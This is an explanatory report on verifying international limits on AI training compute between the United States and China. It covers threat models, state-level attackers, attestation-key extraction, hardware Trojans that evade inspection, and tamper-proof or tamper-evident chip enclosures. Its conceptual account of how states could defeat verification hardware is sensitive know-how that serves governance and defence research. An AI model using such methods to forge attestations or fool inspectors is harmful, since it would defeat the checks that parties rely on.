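# Threat models and deterrence by detection in verifying AI hardware against states

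## What is being checked, and by whom?

Verification lets each party to an international agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. Nuclear arms control used satellites, seismometers and on-site inspectors, and since about 2020 a small research field has been working out equivalents for artificial intelligence. Most of that work concerns hardware. Advanced AI needs very large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count and watch, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rests much of its case for hardware-centred checks on this difference.

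The chips are in buildings that the suspected cheater owns and guards. The value of a check there depends on what one assumes about the cheater. If a state will do anything to cheat, the verification equipment has to withstand everything that state can do to it. If the state would rather comply than run, say, a one-in-three risk of exposure, much simpler equipment may be enough.

In a simple case, the United States and China each promise not to train any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, and each lets the other check its data centres. Nobody has signed an agreement like this, though some published proposals include such a cap.

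### Chips, training runs and the cap

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel. Companies wire thousands of them into clusters in data centres, which supply electricity and cooling. The chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its billions of numbers over weeks or months until its outputs are good. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. The cap applies only to training, but most chips that can run a model can also train one, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 study by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects AI development under current conditions to end in human extinction). A rival therefore can't rely on a state's claim that its chips are only serving customers.

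Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single addition or multiplication. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents in order to express a mixed fleet as one number. The size of a training run is then:

chips × peak speed per chip × fraction of peak achieved × seconds

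Suppose the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP (an illustrative figure) and clusters run at 40 per cent of peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches the cap in about 29 days, one of 10,000 in about 290 days, and one of 1,000 in about eight years. A small hidden cluster thus takes much longer to become a danger than a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore covers only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months.

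A treaty could cap processing speed, in FLOP per second, instead of total FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) mentions both options. A speed limit seems easier to verify because counting the chips in a cluster is nearly enough to check it, whereas for a limit on total FLOP the verifier must track what the chips did over months.

Either way, the cap is a stand-in for how capable and dangerous the models are, which is what the two governments care about. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy, and it gets worse over time because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate problem from verification. Even if inspectors prove that a run stayed below the cap, negotiators may still have set the cap at the wrong level.

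### Prover, verifier and threat model

The prover is the party that claims to comply and whose hardware is examined, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim. In the example, each state is both, so it must accept at home whatever intrusion it demands of its rival.

There is a serious risk that a verifier will use its access to steal. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from leading US models, a charge that China's Commerce Ministry dismissed as groundless. An American official deciding whether to let Chinese inspectors into a building full of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will remember that accusation. Harack and colleagues regard the tradeoff between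 transparency and security as the central political obstacle to some kinds of agreement. For the same reason, most designs try to let the verifier confirm that a rule is being followed without seeing the models, data or code.

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they can do, what they want and what they fear. A threat model for the training cap might be as follows.

The attacker is the prover's own government, acting through its agencies and through companies that answer to it. This government decides who enters the data centre and can order its engineers to keep silent. In both countries, it can also call on domestic firms that design and make chips. A company might also break the cap without its government's knowledge, in which case the government could become the inspectors' ally.

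The state's aims are harder to determine. It may want a breakout, a secret or sudden advance that gives it a decisive lead before its rival can respond. Or it may only want insurance because it suspects that the rival is already cheating. Good evidence that the rival is complying removes the motive for insurance but doesn't discourage a breakout, and might even tempt a state to try one, since a rival that keeps the rules is easier to overtake.

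Both sides' fear of falling behind is partly on public record. When Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, President Trump said such efforts could let China eclipse the United States. The Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a plan to contain China, KPBS reported. In the example, a state caught cheating risks falling behind, because its rival may drop the cap and race. But a state that expects to fall behind anyway has less to lose from being caught, and the same fear can push it towards cheating.

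Published designs tend to describe what a state could do in more detail than what might deter it. Baker and colleagues, for instance, count verification as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal their violations. That definition specifies the attacker and its determination, but not what might weaken that determination. It also concerns secret cheating, whereas a state can violate a treaty openly, for example by expelling the inspectors. The verifier then has nothing left to detect, but Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself.

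### Three routes to cheating

A state that wants to train above the cap needs chips, which it can get in three ways. Koopmanschap and Barten adapted this division from a 2025 treaty proposal by Scher and colleagues.

A state can do forbidden work on declared chips. For example, a data centre known to both governments might report a month of inference when part of the cluster was training an oversized model. Inspectors know where the chips are, so they need to check what ran on them. They can post people and cameras on site, compare the logs with power readings, or rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Koopmanschap and Barten think this problem is solvable, mainly because the parties can still switch the chips off and confirm that they stay off if more sophisticated methods fail.

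A state can divert new chips before anyone registers them. This is easier to detect because the supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the world's advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few dozen sites or fewer could in principle follow each chip from the factory to its data centre. This is less reassuring for the United States and China, because both have chip factories on their own soil and each would have to trust its inspectors to see everything that leaves the other's plants.

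A state can also hold back existing chips that it never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and an agreement would have to start from each side's own declaration of what it holds. If tracking of new chips works, the hidden stock cannot grow, and the search for it is mostly a task for the agreement's first months. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this search to be the first part of verification to fail, because as algorithms improve, a dangerous training run needs fewer chips, and a smaller facility is harder to tell apart from other buildings. They also found that the eight proposals they compared give more attention to declared chips than to diverted or hidden ones. Their optimism about declared and newly made chips covers only technical feasibility, since their analysis sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes.

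The threat model depends on how the state cheats. If it does forbidden work on declared chips, its engineers have to defeat the verifier's instruments at a site where the verifier has a right to be. A state that uses a hidden data centre instead has to conceal it from foreign intelligence, and depends on the silence of everyone who built it or works there.

### Where the checks sit

Some checks are built into the chip, which may keep a log of its own activity or issue an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what it is running. Baker and colleagues judge that no other method offers as close a view of the computation. However, the verifier has to trust the chip's design, the factory that made it and the secret key inside it, while the prover holds the chip. MIRI notes that current chip security is not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from obtaining that key.

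Other checks use equipment installed outside the chips. A network tap copies the data that passes between chips so that analysts can compare it with the declared work. Analog sensors record signals such as power use, from which analysts estimate how much computing the cluster did and whether the declared jobs account for it. Engineers from both states can examine this equipment before installation, and some versions can be added to chips already in use. However, these checks require extra hardware, because the devices need protected enclosures and the analysis needs a small separate cluster that both sides trust.

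The remaining evidence comes from whistleblowers, staff interviews, satellite images, intercepted communications and spies. Harack and colleagues distinguish cooperative verification, in which the prover actively participates, from unilateral verification, which a state carries out without the other's help. A state can use satellites and spies without a treaty, and can keep using them if the treaty collapses. Satellites and spies can show the main features of a rival's programme, such as its data centres and power supply, but they do not reliably reveal what a given cluster is computing. For verifying the cap, unilateral methods are therefore most useful for finding undeclared sites, and cooperative methods for detecting false reports from declared ones.

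The methods that rely on people could start with little preparation, but the technical ones would need more. In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could get round both the on-chip and the external checks until research had advanced a good deal. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computation could not yet be verified, but could be within a few years if governments made a serious effort. By mid-2026 the first pilots were under way. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo describes its own work on a system that reruns computations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. These trials are on racks, but the cap would require checks on clusters of 100,000 chips.

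### The position in December 2026

The United States and China have no agreement that limits AI training or opens data centres to inspection. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary told reporters that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that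 humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither the incident channel nor the agreement on military decisions would require counting chips.

People inside the industry have pressed for something stronger. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A few days later it had 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories were asking for the means to slow down,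 not for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, objected that "pacing" is vague and could cover many policies. It still recommended that the government help build a fully verifiable data centre and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Amodei's proposals deal mostly with companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made coordination with authoritarian governments the last of three steps and warned that compliance would be hard to verify. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and rules on the pace of the frontier. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*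 reports that he also prefers thresholds based on what a model can do to caps on computing power. A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely than a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the verifier would have to test the models, and MIRI describes the science of such tests as in its early stages. Embedded evaluators also work under a government that can punish a company for deceiving them, and no such authority exists between two states.

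The most detailed public proposal for a deal between the United States and China is *AI 2040: Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a year-by-year scenario in which the American government chooses wisely and every other country follows its own interests. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes how the deal would work. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. A ceiling on AI capability then rises at the same rate in both countries until the mid-2030s, when they hold it at about the level of the best human minds and use those systems to work on making more powerful AI safe. Kokotajlo's team want the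 deal to hold even if each side tries its hardest to cheat, and they allow for a small share of chips that nobody finds.

They think China would accept because it is behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) similarly argues that China will not sign anything that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei, by contrast, wants both safety coordination with China and export controls on advanced chips, which Beijing already regards as containment. If China signed on those terms, it would gain more from a secret training run than under Plan A, so inspectors would need to assume it would try harder to cheat.

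## What can a state do to AI hardware?

Inspectors who expect a state to try hard to cheat still have to judge what it could achieve. Security researchers have mostly studied attackers with fewer advantages than a prover's government, so their findings need some adjustment before they apply to a treaty.

### Two scales of attacker

RAND, an American research organisation, ranks attacks by the people, time and money behind them. Its 2024 study of the theft of AI models from companies, *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, so that a company could tell which thieves a given defence would stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research ideas.

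| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
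| OC4 | 100 specialists from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

The levels describe operations, so one state can work at several of them. The leading cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but they reserve OC5 operations for a handful of priorities, which would probably include a breakout.

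The budgets can be misleading because a state reuses tools and access it has already paid for, so a further attack costs much less than the first. As a rough indication of this standing investment, RAND cites the US Department of Defense's 2020 budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and a statement by the FBI's then director implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. There is little public evidence about what this money buys. The experts RAND consulted agreed far more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and many of those with a national security background said that most of the top-level attacks they knew of had never become public.

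Both studies concern thieves, who have to gain access that a prover already has. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect themselves in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, and a prover's government has this power. An attack that would require an OC5 operation from a foreign service might therefore take the prover very little effort.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers attackers who have physical access to the chip and divides them into three tiers. Commercial actors want to avoid licence costs or reporting duties. They mostly look for weaknesses in software and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip), and Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle stop them. Well-resourced non-state actors can also attack some chips physically, with tools that anyone can buy. States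 also have specialised laboratories that can examine and alter a chip's circuits, and they may be able to change chips before delivery.

A protection that is adequate against one tier may fail against the next. James Petrie has proposed putting off-switches of about 40,000 transistors each inside AI chips. Ten thousand of them would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that a switch this small has room for the defences against physical attack that makers of payment cards have had to add. If Ansari is right, the design might fail even against the middle tier.

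Some work on verification assumes the top of both scales. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* takes as its hardest case a prover and a verifier that both have the world's most advanced cyberoffence. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, call for protection against tampering by well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. That level of protection is expensive even for a willing owner. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, keeping models safe from the most advanced states would require purpose-built facilities with one-way data links, fixed software and limited connectivity.

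### Attacks on chips the state holds

A state can take its own chips to a laboratory, study them for months and destroy as many as it likes. For a cheater, the most valuable thing inside is often the secret key the chip uses to sign its attestations. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracts this key can fake the chip's location.

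Chipmakers have built attestation into a set of features called confidential computing, which lets a cloud customer keep data hidden from the company that runs the machine. In 2025, academic researchers with equipment costing under $1,000 defeated attestation on current Intel and AMD server processors, and on Nvidia AI chips that work with them. That is an OC1 budget, although the researchers' skill was far above OC1. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to resist such physical attacks. That fits their market, since a cloud company has little reason to attack its own machines. Ansari notes that confidential computing generally leaves sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, and that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself from them.

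The longer record is mixed. Baker and colleagues list several cases in which individual researchers with little money defeated leading companies' hardware security. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. But Apple has made the iPhone much harder to break into than it was in the early 2010s, so years of investment can improve security. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products before release.

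These attacks don't help a cheating state much if it has to repeat them on every chip. A small cluster would take years to reach the cap, so the state would have to subvert at least thousands of chips. Ansari argues that probing or editing that many chips one by one in a laboratory is economically implausible, even for a state.

RAND's figures allow a rough test of this claim. Suppose an OC5 operation spends $1 billion and employs 1,000 specialists for two years on a cluster of 100,000 chips. That is $10,000 and about five working days per chip. Baker and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000, so the attack would cost a third as much as the chips, which a state could afford. Time is the tighter limit, because five days is probably too short to edit the circuits of a chip with nanometre-scale parts and leave it working. Ansari's claim therefore seems right for this kind of attack,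 though more because of skilled labour than because of money.

The cost of attacking many chips is a weaker obstacle when each attack is cheap. At $1,000 a chip, attacking 100,000 chips would cost $100 million, a tenth of the OC5 budget, and the attacker could reuse most of the equipment. The number of keys the attacker needs depends on how inspectors check them. If inspectors accept any genuine signature, the attacker could use a few stolen keys to sign for many machines. But if they tie each key to one numbered chip in a known rack, the attacker needs a key for every chip it wants to misreport.

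### Flaws that every chip shares

A laboratory can also look for a mistake in the chip's design. This is slow work, but it needs only a few chips, because every chip of the same model has the same mistake. If the state can then exploit the mistake through software, it can attack the remaining 99,999 chips with almost no extra work. Ansari's contrast between chip-by-chip attacks and supply-chain compromise leaves out this case.

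The same is true of undisclosed flaws in firmware, operating systems and drivers. To illustrate how analysts usually price such attacks, RAND uses a figure of $500,000 for a serious flaw in the Chrome browser. A state that keeps a stock of flaws pays much less per use. Its main risk is that someone else finds a flaw, because the software's maker can then patch it and the attack stops working everywhere at once.

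Flaws in the hardware last longer because, as Baker and colleagues note, makers typically cannot fix them after manufacture, so the parties must either live with the flaw or replace the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion at their price of $30,000 each. The fleet has since grown, and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips implies a cost of about $600 billion at the same price. No government would pay that over a suspicion, so a verification scheme that relies on the chips' own security would probably have to keep using chips with known flaws.

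### Changes made before delivery

Third, a state could build the cheat into the chip. A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made during a chip's design, manufacture or packaging. It might make the chip under-report its work, or leak the key that signs its attestations.

The main obstacle for an attacker is access. The experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study thought that even amateurs could attack the software supply chain, for example by planting bad code in open-source packages. They rated the hardware supply chain as much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, who lack the necessary relationships with manufacturers. A state has these relationships with its own firms. The United States could put pressure on Nvidia, which designs its chips in California, and China could put pressure on Huawei. Each would find it much harder to alter the other's chips. O'Gara and colleagues observe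 that most of the leading suppliers are in the United States and allied countries. This gives some reassurance to American inspectors checking Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre, but it doesn't help Chinese inspectors trust the Nvidia chips in an American one.

Ansari is right that this kind of attack scales, because one change to the design appears on every chip in the production run. But a new chip takes years to design and make, so a state must plan the attack years in advance, and it cannot add this kind of Trojan to chips already in its data centres. The attack also leaves evidence in every chip, so an inspector can take apart any one of them and find the Trojan, provided they recognise it.

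### Can an inspector recognise a Trojan?

The best-known reason for doubt is a Trojan that Georg Becker and three colleagues presented at a conference in 2013. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), the extended version of their paper, describes how the Trojan alters the doping of existing transistors, meaning the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. The Trojan adds no transistors or wires, and all the wiring looks normal, so comparing the chip with a known good one under a microscope would usually reveal nothing.

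Becker and colleagues applied the idea to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Cryptographic keys are only as strong as the random numbers behind them. An unaltered generator of this type has 2¹²⁸ possibilities, far too many to search, but the altered one had 2ⁿ, where the attacker chooses n. If n is 32, that is about four billion, which a computer can try quickly. The altered design still passed its built-in self-test, and its numbers passed the standard randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They did not find or plant a Trojan in Intel's products, and they noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

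Better tests of the chip's output might not expose the change. The built-in self-test (BIST) missed it because the test compresses the circuit's answers into a short signature, and, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains, a faulty circuit can occasionally produce the right signature. This hardly matters with accidental faults, but an attacker who knows the test can make the altered circuit produce the right signature. The randomness tests check only whether numbers look random, and numbers can look random to everyone except the person who knows how the chip makes them.

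The part of the random number generator that Becker and colleagues altered is deterministic, so a tester who could see its input could calculate what an unaltered chip would produce and compare. Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a mailing-list post written when their paper appeared, concluded that chip companies should let users see the generator's raw output. He did not want to have to trust every person in a long supply chain, though he was not accusing the engineers. Output tests are less useful against the second Trojan in Becker and colleagues' paper, which made a protected encryption circuit leak secrets through a side channel, a physical by-product of computing such as power use.

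Inspectors could measure side channels, for example by looking for chips that draw slightly more power than a trusted copy. According to Becker and colleagues, this typically finds only Trojans larger than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, even a ten-thousandth is 8 million transistors, which is 200 times the size of one of Petrie's complete security blocks.

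The remaining method is to inspect chips with microscopes. *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum, describes how Endres Puschner and colleagues tested this in 2023 on four generations of chips, with features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. The researchers could not alter finished chips, so they altered the design files and checked whether an algorithm could find the mismatches between the files and several thousand electron-microscope images of the chips. It found 37 of 40, and all three it missed were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most recent. The algorithm also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which engineers assemble a chip.

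Puschner called the results cause for cautious optimism. The false-alarm rate was low, at about one cell in 3,000, but at that rate an AI chip with a billion such cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and somebody would have to examine them. The H100 also belongs to a much later generation than any chip tested.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chip generations contain cells that have different functions but look the same, or nearly so, and that the smallest generation has the most. The Bochum team had hoped that better microscopes and cleaner rooms might solve the problem at 28 nanometres. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues went back to the same images, averaged many pictures of each type of cell to remove dust and noise, and then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions.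 They found all of the 2023 changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. They also designed a demonstration backdoor in a small open-source processor that this kind of inspection would not reveal.

The 37 out of 40 figure is not the chance of catching a state, because the 2023 team did not choose its changes to be hard to see. A state that knows how inspectors look at chips would choose the changes they are least likely to notice. As a practical defence, Dorschel and colleagues suggest using software to list the lookalike cells in advance, so that designers of sensitive chips can avoid them with little increase in area or loss of speed. More sensitive imaging can also tell some of the lookalikes apart and make doping visible, though using it across a whole chip would be expensive.

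In all of these experiments, the inspector has an honest design to compare the chip with. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may not have one under a treaty. If the designer is a firm in the prover's country, the Trojan may be in the design itself, and the chip will then match its design files. The verifier has to check both that the chip matches the design and that the design contains no backdoor, which requires the firm to disclose much of its intellectual property.

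Microscope inspection also destroys the chip, so inspectors could only use it on a random sample. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest that laboratories could work on different layers of several identical chips at once, or examine only the part of the chip that handles security. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, finds that no single countermeasure gives enough protection. It recommends combining several and concentrating them on the chips where a successful attack would matter most.

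### Power over firms and staff

A government can easily use its authority over its own people. It can order a data-centre operator to file false reports, give its engineers legal cover, intercept their communications and punish anyone who talks. RAND lists legal cover and interception among the resources of OC4 and OC5 operations, and no criminal group has anything comparable.

This power is harder to scale than it seems, because each additional participant might tell an inspector. Baker and colleagues expect the value of whistleblower programmes to depend on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Laboratory attacks on 100,000 chips would involve something like the 1,000 specialists of an OC5 operation, plus the technicians who remove and replace the chips. Changing a design file could involve very few people. Dorschel and colleagues note that a single person with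 access to the files could make the kind of change they studied without the rest of the factory knowing. A state that controls the right firm and starts early enough could therefore compromise many chips through the supply chain without a matching rise in cost or in the number of people who know.

### What AI changed in 2026

AI has made software easier to attack. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* counts more than 100,000 by mid-November, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The count includes only reported flaws, and a state would not report those it wanted to use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviews the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. It finds a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead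 of the trend, and a less certain gain in finding them.

RAND's levels measure an attack by the people and money it requires, but these measures mean less when AI agents do part of the work. In an essay published by IFP, members of the team behind the levels expect AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. A criminal group may soon, therefore, be able to carry out software attacks that only an intelligence agency could in 2024. AI makes less difference to hardware attacks. A model can help plan a hardware Trojan, but it does not give an attacker a chip factory, a failure-analysis laboratory or authority over Nvidia's engineers, which remain the clearest differences between a state and other attackers.

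Defenders have gained too. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program or circuit does what its specification says. Baker and colleagues described it in 2025 as labour-intensive and hard to apply to complex systems. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs could remove many of the software flaws that a prover might exploit, but they cannot rule out an altered transistor in the chip that runs the code.

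On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

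Attestations are signatures, so they are only as strong as the algorithm that produces them. If AI chips sign with a weak algorithm, a state that knows how to break it might be able to forge attestations for 100,000 chips as easily as for one, without opening any of them or tampering with the supply chain. Firmware updates might not fix this. As Ansari noted in April, cryptographic functions built into hardware cannot be swapped out, so when one becomes obsolete the owner has to replace the chip.

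The two companies told the US government before they told the public. In the example of the training cap, American officials may therefore know whether the signatures on American chips can be forged, while the Chinese inspectors who rely on those signatures do not. Until the companies name the algorithms, those inspectors have good reason to distrust any attestation that does not use the post-quantum standards.

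## How can checks work on hardware a state controls?

If a state might be able to forge a chip's signature, inspectors need some other reason to believe what a data centre reports. They could lock the chip in a case that erases its keys when someone opens it. A cheaper case might only show afterwards that someone had opened it. Inspectors could also leave the chip alone and measure the traffic going in and out. All of these designs must also guard against a verifier that wants to steal the models it is inspecting.

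### A guard beside every chip

The most ambitious proposal is FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, simpler processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through this guard processor, which can encrypt, sign or block it.

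To check the training cap, the guard processors would attach a receipt to each intermediate result, giving the number of operations behind it. The next processor would add its own work to the total. Following the receipts back to the model's random starting numbers would give the FLOP for the whole run. The system could then report that a model with a certain fingerprint took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, without reporting anything else. It could also refuse any step that would take the total over the cap. Petrie and colleagues wanted the system to be able to prevent violations because some might do too much damage for punishment to help.

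The enclosure prevents the owner from bypassing the guard. A fine conducting mesh runs through its walls, and cutting the mesh changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a response. A battery keeps the sensors running if the power fails. In the 2024 design, the response erased the secret keys and destroyed the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) makes the destruction optional. If the chip isn't destroyed, a state that breaks in may have a working chip that can no longer sign reports, and the verifier has to notice that the reports have stopped and react. Ansari reports that the FlexHEG team now doubts that fully automatic enforcement is feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

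Similar enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for more than 20 years, and IBM sells one with the highest American security rating for such hardware. AI chips give off far more heat, but Petrie and colleagues calculate that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimetres of copper would run at 62°C if the outside were at 20°C. They could not say whether a state can defeat the best enclosures, or at what cost per chip.

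Like any other chip, the guard processor could contain a hidden Trojan. Petrie and colleagues suggest publishing its design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips, or putting three processors from different manufacturers in each enclosure and following the majority. Someone could also divert an AI chip before it reaches the enclosure, and that chip would be unrestricted unless its maker had paired it with one particular guard.

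The larger problem is time. Petrie and colleagues aimed for a design that factories could make at scale within two to four years. In April 2026, Ansari noted that nobody had fabricated it or tested it against physical attack. He estimated that the mechanisms a treaty most needs would take six to eight years or more, including four years for new chips to spread. The millions of AI chips already in use would have no guard.

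### Seals and inspectors

Ansari argues for a lower standard against states. Hardware doesn't have to stop a government from interfering with it, provided the interference leaves traces that inspectors can find later. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN agency that checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). The IAEA can't make it impossible to divert uranium, but it keeps accounts of the declared material and compares them with evidence from visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, so a diversion is likely to leave a discrepancy.

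For AI chips, the accounts would be a register of numbered chips. Inspectors would visit, check the numbers and seals in some racks against the register, and send a few chips to a laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes connecting the chips' own attestations to tamper-evident cameras and door logs, which would give outside auditors evidence of the building's physical state as well as its software. Petrie and colleagues expect tamper-evident enclosures to be quicker to build than FlexHEG's, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. Engineers might even be able to add them to existing H100s. But tamper-evident enclosures help only if inspectors can get in, and if detecting the violation can wait until they do.

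An unbroken seal shows that nobody opened the chip, but not what the chip computed. A state could exploit a firmware flaw or forge the chip's signatures to produce a false report without breaking the seal. Tamper evidence can therefore protect a measuring instrument but can't do the measuring itself. Ansari also points out two limits of the nuclear comparison: chips aren't radioactive, so passive detectors at a border can't pick them up, and the IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

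### Why not build a chip that both sides trust?

In the MIRI working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya urges researchers to put much less effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. His two reasons are the experience of nuclear arms control and the kind of Trojan that Becker and colleagues demonstrated, which changes no wiring.

Inspectors can measure a container's radiation to confirm that it holds a warhead, but the full measurement could also reveal how the warhead works. Engineers therefore developed the information barrier, a device that takes in the measurement and displays only a yes or a no. The host worries that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspectors worry that it will display a yes for a fake warhead, yet both have to trust the same electronics.

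Cankaya describes two attempts to build equipment that both sides could trust. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that they could both inspect completely. TRIS used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum. By his account, three decades of this work produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal custom chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

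This is a strong argument against certifying an AI chip with 80 billion transistors. It is weaker against certifying FlexHEG's guard processor, which could be much simpler, although the guard would still have to run general-purpose programs and keep up with the AI chip.

Scher and Thiergart saw the same difficulty in a shared data centre where both states could rerun each other's work. Both states would need confidence that none of the many firms in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability, and gaining that confidence might take years of collaboration. They left open the possibility that several layers of ordinary security would be enough even if the chips were insecure.

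In Cankaya's design, each state relies only on digital devices it made itself, and the two states jointly inspect parts that contain no logic. These are mainly fibre splitters, which copy a light signal through fused strands of glass, and data diodes, which let a signal travel in only one direction. An inspector can check a splitter with a microscope.

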